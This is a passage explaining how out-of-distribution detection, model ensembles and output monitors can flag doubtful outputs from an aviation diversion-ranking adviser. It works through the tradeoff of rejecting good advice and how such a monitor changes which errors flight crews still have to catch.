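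Fixed rules can't cover everything, so researchers have also developed ways for models to flag their own doubtful outputs. Valentin discusses uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. His example is a model that estimates an aircraft's position and direction on a runway from a camera image. He notes that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores. Catching more of the unfamiliar inputs then means rejecting more of the familiar ones too.

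New combinations of familiar features, such as a wet runway and a strong crosswind, are even harder to detect. Valentin proposes removing some combinations from the training data and then testing the model on them. The adviser's manufacturer could do this with wet runways in strong crosswinds. It could also train several models and withhold the ranking when they disagree, although models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

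A monitor that withholds dangerous advice can also withhold good advice. Suppose it stops 80 of the 100 dangerous rankings in 100,000 diversions, but also stops 5% of the good ones. It would withhold about 5,000 good rankings, or more than 60 for each dangerous one it stopped. Crews would then have to plan those diversions by hand, some of them in bad weather and after years of using the adviser. An advantage of restricting the adviser's use in advance is that crews know before a flight when they will have to do without it.

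A monitor also changes which errors crews have to catch. It will probably remove the obvious ones, such as a runway that is too short, and leave those that agree with all the available data. If crews caught 90% of errors in a test without the monitor, the manufacturer cannot assume they would catch 90% of the remaining 20. It has to test crews again with errors the monitor misses.
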